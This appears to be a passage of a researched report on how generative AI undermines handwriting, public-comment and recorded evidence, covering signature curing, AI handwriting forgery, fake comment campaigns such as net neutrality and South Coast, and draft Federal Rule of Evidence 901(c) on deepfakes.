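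A challenged voter can often "cure" the ballot by confirming that it is theirs. Officials contact the voter through details already on file, which provides a check through a second channel. Washington voters cured about three in five challenged ballots in time. At that rate, the strict regime above would still discard about 1.35 million genuine votes. Ballotpedia's *Ballot curing rules by state, 2024* counts 33 states that required officials to notify voters of signature problems and let them make corrections. Mississippi had "no steps for curing a mail-in" ballot in November 2026, according to a state spokesperson quoted in Saksa's *Confusion over Mississippi mail ballot curing rule puts votes at risk* (2026).

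How officials run the process probably matters as much as the right to cure a ballot. ACLU-PA's *Mail Ballots, Notice-and-Cure, and the 2024 Election* found that the share of faulty ballots cured in Pennsylvania ranged from 20% to 70% by county, a figure that covers all types of error. Disputes can also continue after voters respond. In Maui, six voters declared in 2024 that there was nothing wrong with the signatures officials had called deficient, but Hawaii's supreme court upheld the county's process, Fortune (2024) reported. Beck's *Why more Maricopa County mail ballots were rejected compared to 2022* (2026) reports that supervisors in the Arizona county are questioning signature checks because the rejection rate was higher in 2026 than in 2022.

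Ballot tracking can catch the opposite error, a forged signature that passes. Many election offices text or email a voter after mailing out a ballot and again after receiving it back. A voter who learns that the office has received a ballot they never returned can report it, even if the signature looked genuine.

### Copying a hand with AI

Handwriting generators can write words that the imitated person never wrote. *Generating Synthetic Data with Diffusion Models for Writer Identification* (2026) describes DiffusionPen, which takes a few images of someone's handwriting and the text to be written. The program converts the images into a numerical description of the style and separately encodes the letters of the text. Guided by the style description and the encoded text, it then removes noise step by step from a random image until a handwritten word remains.

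Newer systems need only one sample of a person's handwriting. Dai and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Diffusion Mimicker for Handwritten Text Generation*, showed people 30 real samples and then asked them to sort real handwriting from their system's output. The participants were right 49% of the time, no better than guessing. That shows the output looks human, but not that it looks like a particular person's writing. *InkShield* (Xiong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same system for that resemblance, using software that ranks possible writers. The software ranked the imitated person first for only 12% of the generated samples and in the top five for 37%. An imitation like this could fool a stranger more easily than a bank that has the real signature on file.

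A copied or traced signature is suspicious if it exactly matches another, because real signatures vary. A generative model can make each forgery slightly different and add a page of text above it in the same handwriting. Some systems also generate the pen's movements. *BoundInk* (2026) generates pen trajectories that keep a writer's style, which suggests that recorded movement will not stay hard to fake in signing apps that are open to injection attacks. *HandwritingAgent* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to plan pen strokes, and warns that the system could help people forge signatures.

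Examiners may still be able to detect AI-generated forgeries, but there is little research on whether they can. *Generative-adversarial network for falsification of handwritten signatures* (Marcinowski-Prażmowski, 2025) found that traditional examination could expose its generator's forgeries, mostly because the images were of poor quality, a flaw that later systems could correct. OSAC, a body that develops American forensic standards, gave high priority to finding out whether examiners can recognise AI handwriting, and said that no one had yet done the research (*Implications of Artificial Intelligence-generated handwriting/signatures and the effect on handwriting examinations*).

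A printed image of handwriting lacks the dents and ink flow that a pen leaves, but machines can write with pens too. Autopens have signed politicians' letters for decades, and commercial services now sell letters written in pen by robots for a few dollars each. Research on whether examiners can distinguish machine writing from human writing is also limited, according to OSAC's *Detection of Machine Writing versus Human Writing* (2026).

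### What a handwritten letter is worth

Handwriting makes people more likely to respond. A review by Edwards and colleagues (2009), *Methods to increase response to postal and electronic questionnaires*, pooled trials and found that a handwritten address raised the odds of a reply by about a quarter. If 40% of people would reply to a printed envelope, about 45% would reply to a handwritten one. Randy Garner's *Post-it Note Persuasion* (2005) found a larger effect among university staff who were sent a survey. About three quarters returned it when a sticky note carried a handwritten request, about half when the same request was handwritten on the cover letter, and just over a third when there was no handwriting. The sticky note itself clearly accounted for some of the increase. Recipients also had little reason to suspect that a machine had produced the handwriting, so these results show its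 effect when people trusted it.

Legislators' offices seem to care less about whether a message is handwritten. When the Congressional Management Foundation, a non-profit that advises Congress, surveyed congressional staff in 2010, about nine in ten said that individually written letters would influence an undecided member. Almost as many said the same of individual emails, but far fewer said it of form letters. The staff apparently wanted a constituent's own thoughts, which a language model can now imitate in both letters and emails.

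There is less evidence on donors. Samek and Longfield's *Do Thank-You Calls Increase Charitable Giving?* (2023) followed hundreds of thousands of donors and found that a personal thank-you call did not make them give more later. This is a reason to doubt that visible effort always increases giving, though handwritten notes may differ from calls.

Even when a machine supplies both the words and the handwriting, the recipient can infer that someone paid for the letter. At $3 each, 10,000 letters cost $30,000, which would deter a prankster but not an industry lobby. The expense is therefore better evidence of the sender's budget than of anyone's sincerity. Details from a private conversation that appear nowhere online can still be some evidence that a letter is genuine. For anything important, the recipient can confirm the letter through a second channel.

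### Replacing the signature

Electronic signing services mostly ignore the shape of the signature. The service emails a link to the signer and logs when they opened and signed the document, and from which account and internet address. It also stores a digital fingerprint of the text so that later changes can be detected. Many services add a cryptographic signature, which is unrelated to the handwritten kind despite the name. This audit trail is good evidence that someone with access to the account signed that version. It doesn't show who was at the keyboard, and a spouse or assistant may well have the password.

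Many offices instead paste a scanned signature into a file, and anyone who receives the file can copy the signature into another. *AuthSig* (2025) proposes hiding a pattern in the signature image that ties it to one document. A recipient who checks for the pattern would then be able to detect a signature copied from a different document.

Notarisation relies on a witness instead of a comparison of signatures. The signer appears before a notary, who checks an identity document, watches them sign and usually records the event. Most US states also allow this by video, typically with a software check of the document, questions about the signer's personal history and a recording of the session. Video saves the signer a journey but has the same weaknesses as remote face checks and security questions.

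Identity documents are also a weak point. *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* (2026) finds that current generators let users with little skill imitate a document's general appearance, but not the fine material and texture that a forensic check examines. A notary who holds the card can feel it and tilt it under a light, while a notary on a video call depends on the camera and the software. Neither notary needs the signature to match an old one, which helps people whose handwriting has changed with age or after a stroke.

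## Public comments on proposed government rules

Before a US federal agency can make a binding rule, it usually has to publish a draft and invite comments from anyone. This procedure, called notice-and-comment rulemaking, dates from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. Agencies rarely check who wrote a comment, and Regulations.gov, the website most of them use, accepts anonymous ones. Forged comments could do limited harm while officials were looking only for good arguments, and large numbers of them were fairly easy to spot while they all used the same text.

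### What an agency must do with comments

An agency publishes its proposed rule, takes comments for a set period, often 30 or 60 days, and considers the relevant points they raise. When it issues the final rule, it has to explain its choices and answer the significant objections. A court can strike down the rule if the agency ignored an important objection.

The Act doesn't require agencies to weigh the number of comments, as Marcum and Paine note in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (2026). If an agency proposes a safety test for gas heaters and an engineer shows that it gives wrong readings in houses with old chimneys, the agency must deal with that problem. Ten thousand comments that only state opposition to the test don't raise any problem for the agency to answer. Congress usually tells an agency what to consider, such as safety or cost, and Brookings' *Robotic rulemaking*, an essay from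 ChatGPT's first months, explains that the law generally doesn't let agencies decide by public opinion. The number of comments would also be a poor measure of public opinion, because it includes only people who chose to comment.

### Where the count matters anyway

Large comment totals still make news. In 2026 reporters cited 500,000 comments on a White House proposal to change the rules for federal grants, when the true number was about 165,000. *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (Marcum and Haddad, 2026) describes how anyone could inflate such a total by submitting one form, without using AI. The form asked people who attached a file how many others it represented, and the site added whatever number they entered, up to 999,999, to the public count. When Marcum and Haddad tried this on a land-management proposal, the count rose from 310 to over a million by the next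 day. They also found a maintenance order for a single aircraft model that listed 656,575 comments received but only four posted, and they could find no other explanation for it. The government removed the question from the form in September 2026.

A federal official who reads the comments can disregard an inflated total. Elected officials have more reason to care about the total, since the people writing may also vote. Advocacy groups therefore run mass comment campaigns, organised efforts to send an agency many similar comments on one proposal. These campaigns are legal and can express real opinions, though a supporter may only have clicked a button. Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator quoted in Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*, says public engagement relies on "some friction, some effort". Form letters had already reduced that effort,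 and AI can now word every letter in a campaign differently.

### When copies gave a campaign away

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received about 22 million comments on its proposal to repeal net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites. The New York attorney general's office concluded in *Fake Comments* (2021) that nearly 18 million of them were fake. Broadband companies had funded a campaign for repeal that submitted more than 8.5 million false comments in the names of real people. The campaign's contractors were supposed to obtain these people's consent but mostly fabricated it. A 19-year-old college student used software to submit 7.7 million comments against repeal under invented names.

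Much of the copying was easy to see in the text. The Pew Research Center's *Public Comments to the Federal Communications Commission About Net Neutrality Contain Many Inaccuracies and Duplicates* (2017) found that only 6% of the comments were unique. Some campaigners had tried to hide the copying. Jeff Kao's *More than a Million Pro-Repeal Net Neutrality Comments were Likely Faked* (2017) found 1.3 million comments that made the same points in the same order, with synonyms swapped. Each looked individual, but the pattern was clear once Kao grouped them.

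The broadband campaign spent $4.2 million on its 8.5 million comments, or about 50 cents each. That money was meant to pay for getting people's consent, so the text was already cheap by comparison. A language model would mainly add variety to the text, which would have made the pattern Kao found much harder to detect.

Max Weiss, then a Harvard student, tested this two years later with GPT-2, an early language model. *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished from Human Submissions* (2019) describes how Weiss trained it on earlier comments about Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Weiss's software then submitted 1,001 generated comments on Idaho's plan to change its programme. They made up 55% of the 1,810 comments received, and Weiss withdrew them after the experiment. Survey participants who tried to tell the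 generated comments from human ones were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Officials who read comments for a living might have done better, but GPT-2 was far weaker than any model in common use today.

Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tried the same thing on elected officials. For *The potential impact of emerging technologies on democratic representation* (2023), they sent more than 32,000 emails to about 7,100 state legislators. Students wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, a successor to GPT-2, wrote the rest. Legislators' offices answered 17.3% of the students' emails and 15.4% of GPT-3's. With so many emails, the gap is unlikely to be chance, so the offices probably responded to some difference in quality, but not nearly enough to screen out machine-written mail. A reply doesn't show that the email changed anyone's mind.

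### AI text, borrowed names and invented people

News reports about fake comments often merge three separate complaints: that AI wrote the text, that someone used a real person's name without consent, and that the commenter does not exist.

AI-written comments are not necessarily deceptive. A resident who asks a chatbot to put an objection into good English is still the person objecting, and Brookings points out that the Act requires only that a commenter be a "person", regardless of who or what drafted the comment.

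Filing a comment under a real person's name without consent misleads the agency and wrongs that person, who may appear on the public record opposing something they support. After the net neutrality case, the law professor Michael Herz called these "malattributed comments", a term that also covers comments from invented people. Invented names can be harder to discover than stolen ones because there is no impersonated person who might find the comment and complain.

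A perfect AI detector would not catch either kind of false name if a person had written the text, and it would flag the honest resident who used AI.

### The South Coast emails

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board voted 7–5 against two rules that would have put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters and set sales targets for electric ones. The board had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, while its agenda items usually attract five comments at most.

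A Los Angeles Times investigation, republished by Government Technology as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, traced the emails to CiviClick, which advertised an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, took credit for the campaign. He is also a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, an opponent of the rules. He did not answer the newspaper's questions about who had paid for the campaign.

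Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that the agency's staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders. Of the five who replied, two said they had sent the email and three said they knew nothing about it.

Three out of five is 60%, but five replies are far too few for a precise estimate across 20,000 emails. The exact 95% confidence interval for the share of false ones runs from about 15% to 95%, or from roughly 3,000 emails to 19,000. Even that range assumes that the five people who replied were typical of everyone the agency contacted, which may not be true. The 60% could be too high because people who have just learned of an email in their name have a good reason to answer, or too low because invented people can't answer at all. The false share among the 172 would be under 2% if everyone who didn't reply had sent a genuine email, and almost 99% if none of them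 had.

To estimate the share to within ten percentage points, the agency would need about 96 replies. At the same response rate, it would have to contact about 3,300 people, and it would still not know whether those who answered were typical. It would learn more by telephoning a few hundred randomly chosen senders until most of them answered.

The three denials are still decent evidence that some people's names appeared without their knowledge, though a person can forget clicking on a campaign's form. Staff also found an email thanking the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that the agency had drafted, and several messages from a single CiviClick address that seemed to come from different people. The shared address doesn't show whether those people gave permission, because a platform that sends emails for its users might well use one address for many of them. CiviClick's chief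 executive, Chazz Clevinger, said that the company had contacted more than half a million people in the region. About one in 25 would have had to agree for all 20,000 emails to be genuine, which can't be ruled out.

The evidence that AI wrote the emails is weaker still. The newspaper reported at the time that it was unclear how the campaign had used AI. Clevinger has since denied to the Los Angeles Times and Takemura that the campaign used any, but confirmed that CiviClick offers clients AI tools for personalising messages. The agency examined the emails' language patterns and metadata and judged them suspect, but according to Planning Magazine it did not conclude that AI had written them. The environmental group Sierra Club, which supported the rules, doubts the denial and wants an investigation. Its *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026)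 quotes a state senator who also asks for one, saying Californians deserve to know who was behind the emails.

Agency insiders told the newspaper that the emails almost certainly influenced the vote. Klink also credited them with "turning the tide", but a consultant has a strong incentive to say so. The board was also under other pressure. A federal prosecutor had threatened to sue over any ban or penalty on gas appliances, almost 40 local governments opposed the rules, and about 250 people joined the meeting, many of them worried about the cost. No one can tell from the 7–5 vote what the board would have done without the emails.

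CiviClick also sent emails supporting a gas pipeline in North Carolina. When two county commissioners there replied to messages that appeared to come from constituents, the constituents said they had not sent them.

### Washington's sign-in list

Residents of Washington State can register as "pro" or "con" on a bill before a legislative hearing. The online form asks for a name, an address and contact details, but the legislature does not appear to verify them. In February 2026 more than 100,000 people seemed to have signed in against a 9.9% tax on income above $1 million. That was a state record, and Republican lawmakers repeatedly cited the opposition as proof that the bill was unpopular.

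One of these opponents was Victoria Hunt, a state senator who had co-sponsored the bill. The Spokesman-Review's *State senator, former congressman among those who allege fraudulent opposition* (2026) reports that Invest in Washington Now, a group that supports the tax, had confirmed more than 100 false entries and counted over 22,251 duplicates for the House hearing. FOX 13 Seattle's *WA lawmakers review duplicate sign-ons on millionaires tax bill* reports that nearly 200 people contacted April Berg, who chairs the House finance committee, about entries they had not made. Berg's statement, *Finance Chair April Berg on Public Comment Manipulation on the Millionaire's Tax* (Washington State House Democrats, 2026), refers to "potentially tens of thousands of instances of fraudulent or duplicate data" and announces an investigation.

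Duplicate entries can be innocent, since an impatient person may press the button twice and two residents can share a name. An impostor who uses each stolen name once leaves no duplicates, so the number of duplicates could be well above or well below the number of false entries. Even if all 22,251 duplicates were "con" entries and the legislature deleted them, more than 77,000 entries opposing the bill would remain. Brian Heywood, a prominent opponent of the tax, similarly said that it would still be the most unpopular bill in the state's history "even with their wildest claims". His claim holds only if most of the remaining names are genuine, which nobody had checked.

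*Legislatures brace for onslaught of AI-generated comments* (Wilson, 2026) describes this as apparently the first such campaign driven by an AI-backed system. The form had a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop automated submissions, but GeekWire's *Group alleges fake sign-ins used to pad apparent opposition* reports that many duplicates arrived within seconds of each other, which Invest in Washington Now took as a sign of automation. AI may have helped to solve the puzzles, but the entries needed only a name and a "con", so an ordinary script with a list of names could have filled them in without a language model.

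### Comments on tax rules

The clearest documented use of AI in federal comments appears in GAO's *Tax Regulations* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office on how the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) handles comments. A 2023 proposal on digital assets, such as cryptocurrency, has 44,821 comments on Regulations.gov. Some of the commenters disclosed that they had used AI, but none of them is known to have used a false identity. Others complained that AI-written submissions were "spamming" the agency and would drown out their own concerns.

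A proposal on clean hydrogen from the same year has 29,989 comments, many of them based on templates that interest groups gave their members. IRS officials told GAO that AI instead writes a different comment for each person, even when all the comments make the same point. Reading 10,000 such comments at three minutes each would take the agency 500 hours, while 10,000 copies of one letter would take little longer to review than a single copy.

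IRS officials told GAO that the volume of comments had not substantially delayed either rule, because they had enough staff at the time. But they also said that they have no way to identify AI-written comments and must consider every unique comment, whoever wrote it. GAO recommended that the IRS adopt a policy on mass comments, including those written with AI.

The four cases differ in what investigators or the people involved have reported.

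| Case | Text written by AI | Real names used without consent | Invented people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net neutrality, 2017 | Not needed; mostly copies and templates | Millions | Millions |
| South Coast, 2025 | Suspected; CiviClick denies it | Three people say so | Not established |
| Washington tax, 2026 | Not needed to sign in | More than 100 people say so | Not established |
| IRS digital assets, 2023 | Some commenters disclosed it | None reported | None reported |

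### How AI can help people comment

Brookings argues that AI could also improve comments. Most people have never seen a professional comment, whereas an industry group can hire lawyers who write them every week. A parent who knows that fireworks terrify small children and pets could ask a chatbot to turn that experience into an organised comment to the Consumer Product Safety Commission. Personal stories sometimes reveal a problem that officials had not expected.

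This benefit depends on the parent having something to tell. Brookings found that ChatGPT could also write several paragraphs against a labour proposal and then rewrite them to support it. The text was about as good as a typical campaign letter and, like many such letters, contained no information from the sender. A helpful comment and an empty one may come from the same tool and read equally well. Officials can tell them apart by looking for facts the agency didn't have, which is roughly what the law already requires of them.

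Fake evidence in public comments is more dangerous than fake support. A study for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, concluded that false names were unlikely to mislead agencies much because of how agencies evaluate comments. Brookings warns that AI changes this by making it easy to add plausible evidence. An agency can still ask for the data behind a claim, but that takes time, and someone who wants to delay a rule could send thousands of plausible claims. If officials respond by distrusting all comments, they will also discount genuine ones. The Administrative Procedure Act does not allow them to dismiss every comment on that ground, though tired officials may do so in practice.

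### Grouping, labelling and verifying comments

In 2021, the Administrative Conference of the United States issued recommendations on mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments. It suggested that agencies use software to find duplicates, and consider posting one example of an identical letter or reporting how many copies they received. It also recommended that agencies flag computer-generated comments, and let people whose names were used without consent ask to have the comment removed or made anonymous. The Environmental Protection Agency already posts single examples. Marcum and Haddad found that a 2026 proposal about which waters federal law protects received 121,798 comments, and that 2,095 were posted, including 47 that each represented a mass campaign.

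Grouping works well for copies. For AI-written variations, an agency could use software that compares meaning instead of wording, but it would have to decide how similar two comments must be to count as one. If the threshold were too low, the software might group the engineer's point about old chimneys with 5,000 general complaints about heaters, and a court could later fault the agency for ignoring it. Staff would need to search each group for points that the posted example lacks. The IRS has software that finds near-duplicates but has used it on only about five tax rules, partly because officials sometimes find it slower than sorting by hand.

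The *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require agencies to verify, "to the greatest extent possible", that a human being submitted each electronic comment. Agencies would also have to label mass comments, and could post one example with the number of similar submissions. The bill states that it should not discourage mass comments. Representative Clay Higgins of Louisiana introduced it as H.R. 9643 after a version in the previous Congress failed to become law, and the House listed it among its papers for a committee meeting on 22 July 2026.

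Verifying that a human submitted each comment would slow down automated floods, but it would not show whether the name on the comment was that person's own or whether they had pasted in AI-written text. The bill separately defines computer-generated comments as those whose substance comes primarily from software, and it requires agencies to adopt a policy on them. Agencies would have trouble applying that definition to a parent who supplied the facts and let a chatbot write the sentences. Cabaldon's California bill, SB 1159, similarly states that AI systems are not members of the public.

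Existing limits on automation are fairly loose. Regulations.gov has a CAPTCHA, but it also lets organisations submit comments automatically, up to a limit that Brookings put at 500 an hour. At that rate, a campaign could submit 720,000 comments over a 60-day comment period. The cap mainly gives the government time to notice abuse and revoke access.

A confirmation email would do more against stolen names, but only if the agency already had the person's email address, because a forger who supplied the address would receive the email. Local agencies could instead mail a code to a random sample of commenters, which would expose many invented people without burdening everyone. South Coast is considering a secure portal and human verification for all comments. Kelly Hickler, a planner quoted by Planning Magazine, suggests asking for no more than a ZIP code, because intrusive checks may put people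 off. A ZIP code is easy to look up, so it would stop only careless forgers. Fees or personhood credentials would be stricter but would burden honest commenters more.

A board that wants to know what share of residents support a rule could commission a survey. A random sample of 1,000 people measures support to within about three percentage points, though refusals to take part can add further error, and no one can shift the result by sending more emails. The board could then read the comments for arguments and facts, as federal agencies are supposed to.

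## Recordings as evidence in court

Before a jury sees a recording, the party offering it has to authenticate it, which means showing that it is what they claim it to be. Courts require this because a recording of something that never happened proves nothing about the case. They have long made this step easy, which carried little risk while few people could produce a convincing fake.

### What Rule 901 asks for

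Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs authentication in American federal courts, and many states have a similar rule. The party offering an item needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it genuine, even if the judge isn't convinced. The *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) acknowledges that this is a low standard.

A witness who knows the scene can usually authenticate a recording of it. A shopkeeper, for example, can testify that a film of a robbery shows the shop and the robbery as they remember them. Rule 901 also accepts testimony from a witness who recognises a recorded voice from having heard the speaker before. The chairman of Fideuram could honestly have identified a recording of the cloned voice as the lawyer's.

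Once the judge admits a recording, the other side can still call its own witnesses, question whoever supplied the file and tell the jury that it is fake. A witness who lies about the recording under oath risks prosecution for perjury. AI hasn't removed any of these protections, but the threat of prosecution doesn't deter a witness who believes a good fake is real, and cross-examination may not expose the mistake.

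### How much a recording proves

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how far the low bar depended on forgery being hard:

odds after seeing the recording = odds before × (chance it would exist if the event happened ÷ chance it would exist if the event did not happen)

Suppose a juror thinks an event is as likely as not to have happened, then sees a recording of it. If the event happened, the chance that such a recording would exist is 0.9. If it didn't, the chance might be 0.01 when forgery is hard. The recording is then 90 times as likely to exist if the event happened, which raises the juror's belief to about 99%. When forgery is easy, the chance of such a recording existing without the event might be 0.3. That reduces the ratio to 3, and the same recording raises the juror's belief to only 75%.

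| Belief before the recording | Belief after, forgery hard | Belief after, forgery easy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 25% |
| 50% | 99% | 75% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 96% |

The top row describes people with no other evidence, such as a tenant whose landlord threatened them when nobody else was in the room. Their recording would once have won a civil case, which requires the claim to be more likely true than not, but it now leaves the juror thinking the claim is probably false. A party with plenty of other evidence loses little, as the bottom row shows.

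The figure of 0.3 is high for most recordings. It is the chance that someone would have made this fake, which depends on motive as well as cost. A petrol station that hands over its camera footage of a crash between two strangers has no reason to fake it, however cheap the software is. A parent who supplies a clip in a bitter custody dispute may have a reason to.

Evidence about the file can restore much of the weight that the recording has lost. Suppose the tenant still has the original on the phone that recorded it, along with a backup from the same night. If the chance of having both is 0.8 for a genuine recording and 0.05 for a fake, they multiply the odds by a further 16. A juror who started at even odds and reached 75% on the recording alone would then reach 98%. This assumes that the phone's records are much harder to fake than the film.

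### The cases so far

The clearest example of a deepfake in an American court is *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield* (2025), a housing dispute in Alameda County, California. The plaintiffs submitted a video that appeared to show a real witness speaking. Judge Victoria Kolakowski noticed that the voice was flat, the face was blurred and the expressions repeated every few seconds. She concluded that AI had produced the video and dismissed the case. The plaintiffs objected that she had only suspected this without proving it, but she refused to reconsider. Because the fake was poor, the case is little guide to how a court would handle a convincing one.

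*Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a federal case in Texas in which a confidential informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material that was convincing enough to get a person indicted. Nobody in court seems to have caught the fake. Prosecutors later had the case dismissed, and the docket gives no reason. The public learned of the fabrication only when a court sentenced the informant for obstructing justice. It is not known whether the informant used AI, and people could stage or edit recordings long before they had it. But the case shows that a fabricated recording can pass through an investigation and a grand jury without anyone publicly testing it.

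*State v. Amyda*, which the Iowa Supreme Court decided on 9 October 2026, concerned the opposite problem, an unsupported claim of fakery. A woman had received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept. Brown (2026) reports in *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* that the woman recognised her bedroom, her clothes, her body and the distinctive tattoo on the defendant's hand. Police never found the device that made the video and could not trace the file's history. The defendant argued that nobody who saw the events or knew how the video was made had vouched for it, and that AI can now produce convincing fakes.

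The court upheld the conviction. Her detailed identification was enough under Iowa's version of Rule 901, and the defence had offered no evidence that anyone had manipulated this video. The result seems sensible on the facts. A forger would have needed to know what the room, the clothes and the tattoo looked like, and few people could have known all three. However, she had been asleep, so she could recognise her room and his hand in the video but could not testify to the event from memory.

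### Fifteen judges

The best count of such disputes comes from the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency. In January 2026 it asked all federal district, magistrate and bankruptcy judges, and the judges of two specialist courts, whether a litigant had challenged a photograph, video or audio recording as a deepfake. According to Brinsa, 931 judges (45%) responded, and 15 of them had seen such a challenge, most only once. Starling Lab (2026), a research centre that works on digital evidence, reports that only five of the 15 thought the courts should consider changing the rules.

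About 1.6% of the judges who responded had encountered the problem, which is strong evidence that deepfake disputes were still rare in federal courts. It is much weaker evidence about how common deepfakes themselves were, because the count includes challenges to genuine videos and misses fakes that fool everyone. As fakes improve, fewer people will think to challenge them, so challenges could fall even as the number of fakes rises.

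The Center noted that some disputes never lead to a filing or a ruling. The Texas case reached the people who write the evidence rules only because a judge mentioned it in a survey response. The survey also left out state courts, which hear most family cases. Brinsa cites a Virginia state judge who told Law.com that family cases had become a hotbed for fabricated images. In those cases, the parties often supply their own photographs and recordings, and both may have a strong motive to cheat.

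### Whether jurors and judges can tell

The low bar matters more because jurors may be unable to spot the fakes a judge lets through. Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier of Florida State University asked 1,783 adults, including judges, lawyers and law students, to sort 28 images, videos, audio clips and passages of text into authentic and AI-generated. Overall, the participants did slightly worse than chance, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026).

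| Type of item | Accuracy | More common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Images | At chance | Accepting fakes |
| Audio | At chance | Accepting fakes |
| Video | Below chance | Rejecting genuine items |
| Text | Below chance | Rejecting genuine items |

Legal training did not improve participants' accuracy. They were also most confident about the type of item they judged least accurately, so a judge can't safely rely on a juror or witness who says they are certain.

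The finding that participants did worse than chance is less dramatic than it sounds, because with nearly 50,000 judgements even a gap of one percentage point would be statistically significant. The scores also depend on the choice of 28 items, an average of seven of each type, and a different set could easily move them above 50%. But the participants were far from good at the task, and that would be hard to explain away.

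They also judged each item only on its content. A juror hears who made the recording, how it reached the court and what other witnesses remember, and may do much better with that help. Wang, Cerrone and Sevier similarly want courts to routinely check a disputed file's origin and chain of custody, and to use technical screening and expert help without treating any single tool as decisive.

### One disputed video under draft Rule 901(c)

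The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the panel of judges and lawyers that proposes changes to the federal rules, had worked on deepfakes at six successive meetings by May 2026. It has drafted a new Rule 901(c) but has not approved it. The draft would keep the low standard for authenticating most recordings and raise it only when a challenger gives the court reason to suspect AI fabrication.

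Suppose a warehouse worker sues over a dismissal and offers a phone video of a manager saying that the older staff have to go. The manager denies saying it. Under the current rule, the worker testifies that they filmed the manager, the judge admits the video, and the company can argue to the jury that it is fake.

Under the draft, the company would normally have to give notice before the trial that it planned to challenge the video as AI-made. It would then have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that someone had used generative AI to fabricate at least part of the video. A broad claim of "deepfake" would not be enough under the committee's draft note, because otherwise every party offering a genuine file could have to pay to defend it.

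Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts rules for the committee, has proposed a list of facts that could support the company's case. Brinsa counts eight, of which at most two concern what a person can see or hear in the recording, such as sound that drifts out of sync with the picture. The others concern the file and the circumstances around it. The company might show that the worker had supplied a forwarded copy instead of the original, that the file's timestamps were inconsistent, and that door records placed the manager in another building.

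If that evidence was sufficient, the worker, as the proponent, would have to persuade the judge that the video was more likely than not authentic. (In the summary in Furman's report, the opponent bears this burden, but under the text of the draft rule, the proponent does.) The worker's own testimony would not ordinarily be enough because, according to the note, a witness may sincerely believe that a fake is real. The worker might also hand over the phone for examination, produce a backup made that evening and call a colleague who had heard the remark. A judge who still thought the video as likely to be fake as authentic would have to exclude it. If the judge admitted it, the company could challenge it again in front of the jury.

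A "more likely than not" standard would still admit much doubtful evidence. A judge who started at even odds in the earlier example would reach 75% on the recording alone, well above the threshold, and the jury would then see a recording that deserved much less trust than earlier recordings did. The higher standard would matter more for the tenant in the top row of the table, whose recording would reach only 25% and be excluded unless the phone or the backup supported it.

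The draft leaves open whether the manager's sworn denial would be enough to start the inquiry. A reasonable person could believe the manager, but if a denial were enough, almost anyone caught on film could force the proponent to prove the film genuine. The draft also applies only to generative AI, so if the Texas informant had used actors or ordinary editing software, the recording would only have to meet the old, low standard. A defendant who suspected a fake but couldn't tell how it was made might not be able to use the rule.

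*Amyda* might also have been a closer case under the draft. The defence pointed to no sign of manipulation, but the prosecution had no original file and no digital history, and a missing original is on Capra's list. If an Iowa judge applying the draft had found these gaps sufficient to trigger the higher standard, the victim's identification alone would not ordinarily have met it. Prosecutors would have had to argue that the tattoo and the other details made a forgery improbable. They may well have succeeded, but a rule meant to stop fakes would have made it harder to use what was probably a genuine recording of a serious crime.

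Wang, Cerrone and Sevier would make the rule easier to invoke. The challenger would need only a specific reason to believe that AI had generated or materially altered the item, and the proponent would then face the same "more likely than not" test. This would help challengers who can't afford an expert, but it would also lead to more disputes over genuine files. Delfino (2025), a law professor who submitted a rival version of Rule 901(c), warned that witness testimony and checks on metadata, the technical details stored with a file, may miss AI manipulation. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher whose talk Starling Lab summarised, would keep the current standard. Lawyers can already challenge a file's origin, custody and integrity, and it is unclear what a higher standard would stop at present.

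The strongest objection to relying on a file's history is the parties' unequal access to it. Brinsa observes that someone usually owns the history. A company can call the administrator of its camera system and produce server logs, while a worker may have only a clip that a colleague forwarded before changing phones. The clip may still be genuine. Courts can reduce this imbalance by ordering the company to disclose its records, but they can't order anyone to produce an original that no longer exists.

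### The liar's dividend

Easy forgery also helps people who have never forged anything, an effect called the liar's dividend. A defendant shown committing a crime in a genuine video can say that AI made it, and the claim is more believable now that people know AI-generated videos exist.

To see its size using the earlier figures, suppose that forgery was very unlikely in a particular case, so that a juror should put the chance at 0.01 and be 99% sure of guilt. If the defence persuades the juror that fakes are everywhere and the chance is 0.3, the juror will be only 75% sure and should acquit, because a conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. The participants in Wang, Cerrone and Sevier's study were too ready to dismiss genuine video even without a lawyer urging them to.

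American judges have some power to prevent this. They can exclude evidence under Rule 403 if its tendency to confuse or mislead the jury substantially outweighs its value. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), a federal appeals court upheld a trial judge's decision to exclude a demonstration of how easy it is to fake a text message, because the defence hadn't tried to connect it to the messages in the case. Judges can also control what lawyers say. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), defence counsel told the jury without any basis that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured", and a federal judge in New York overturned the judgment for the defendant. Furman's report cites both cases as reasons the draft doesn't need a separate provision on the liar's dividend.

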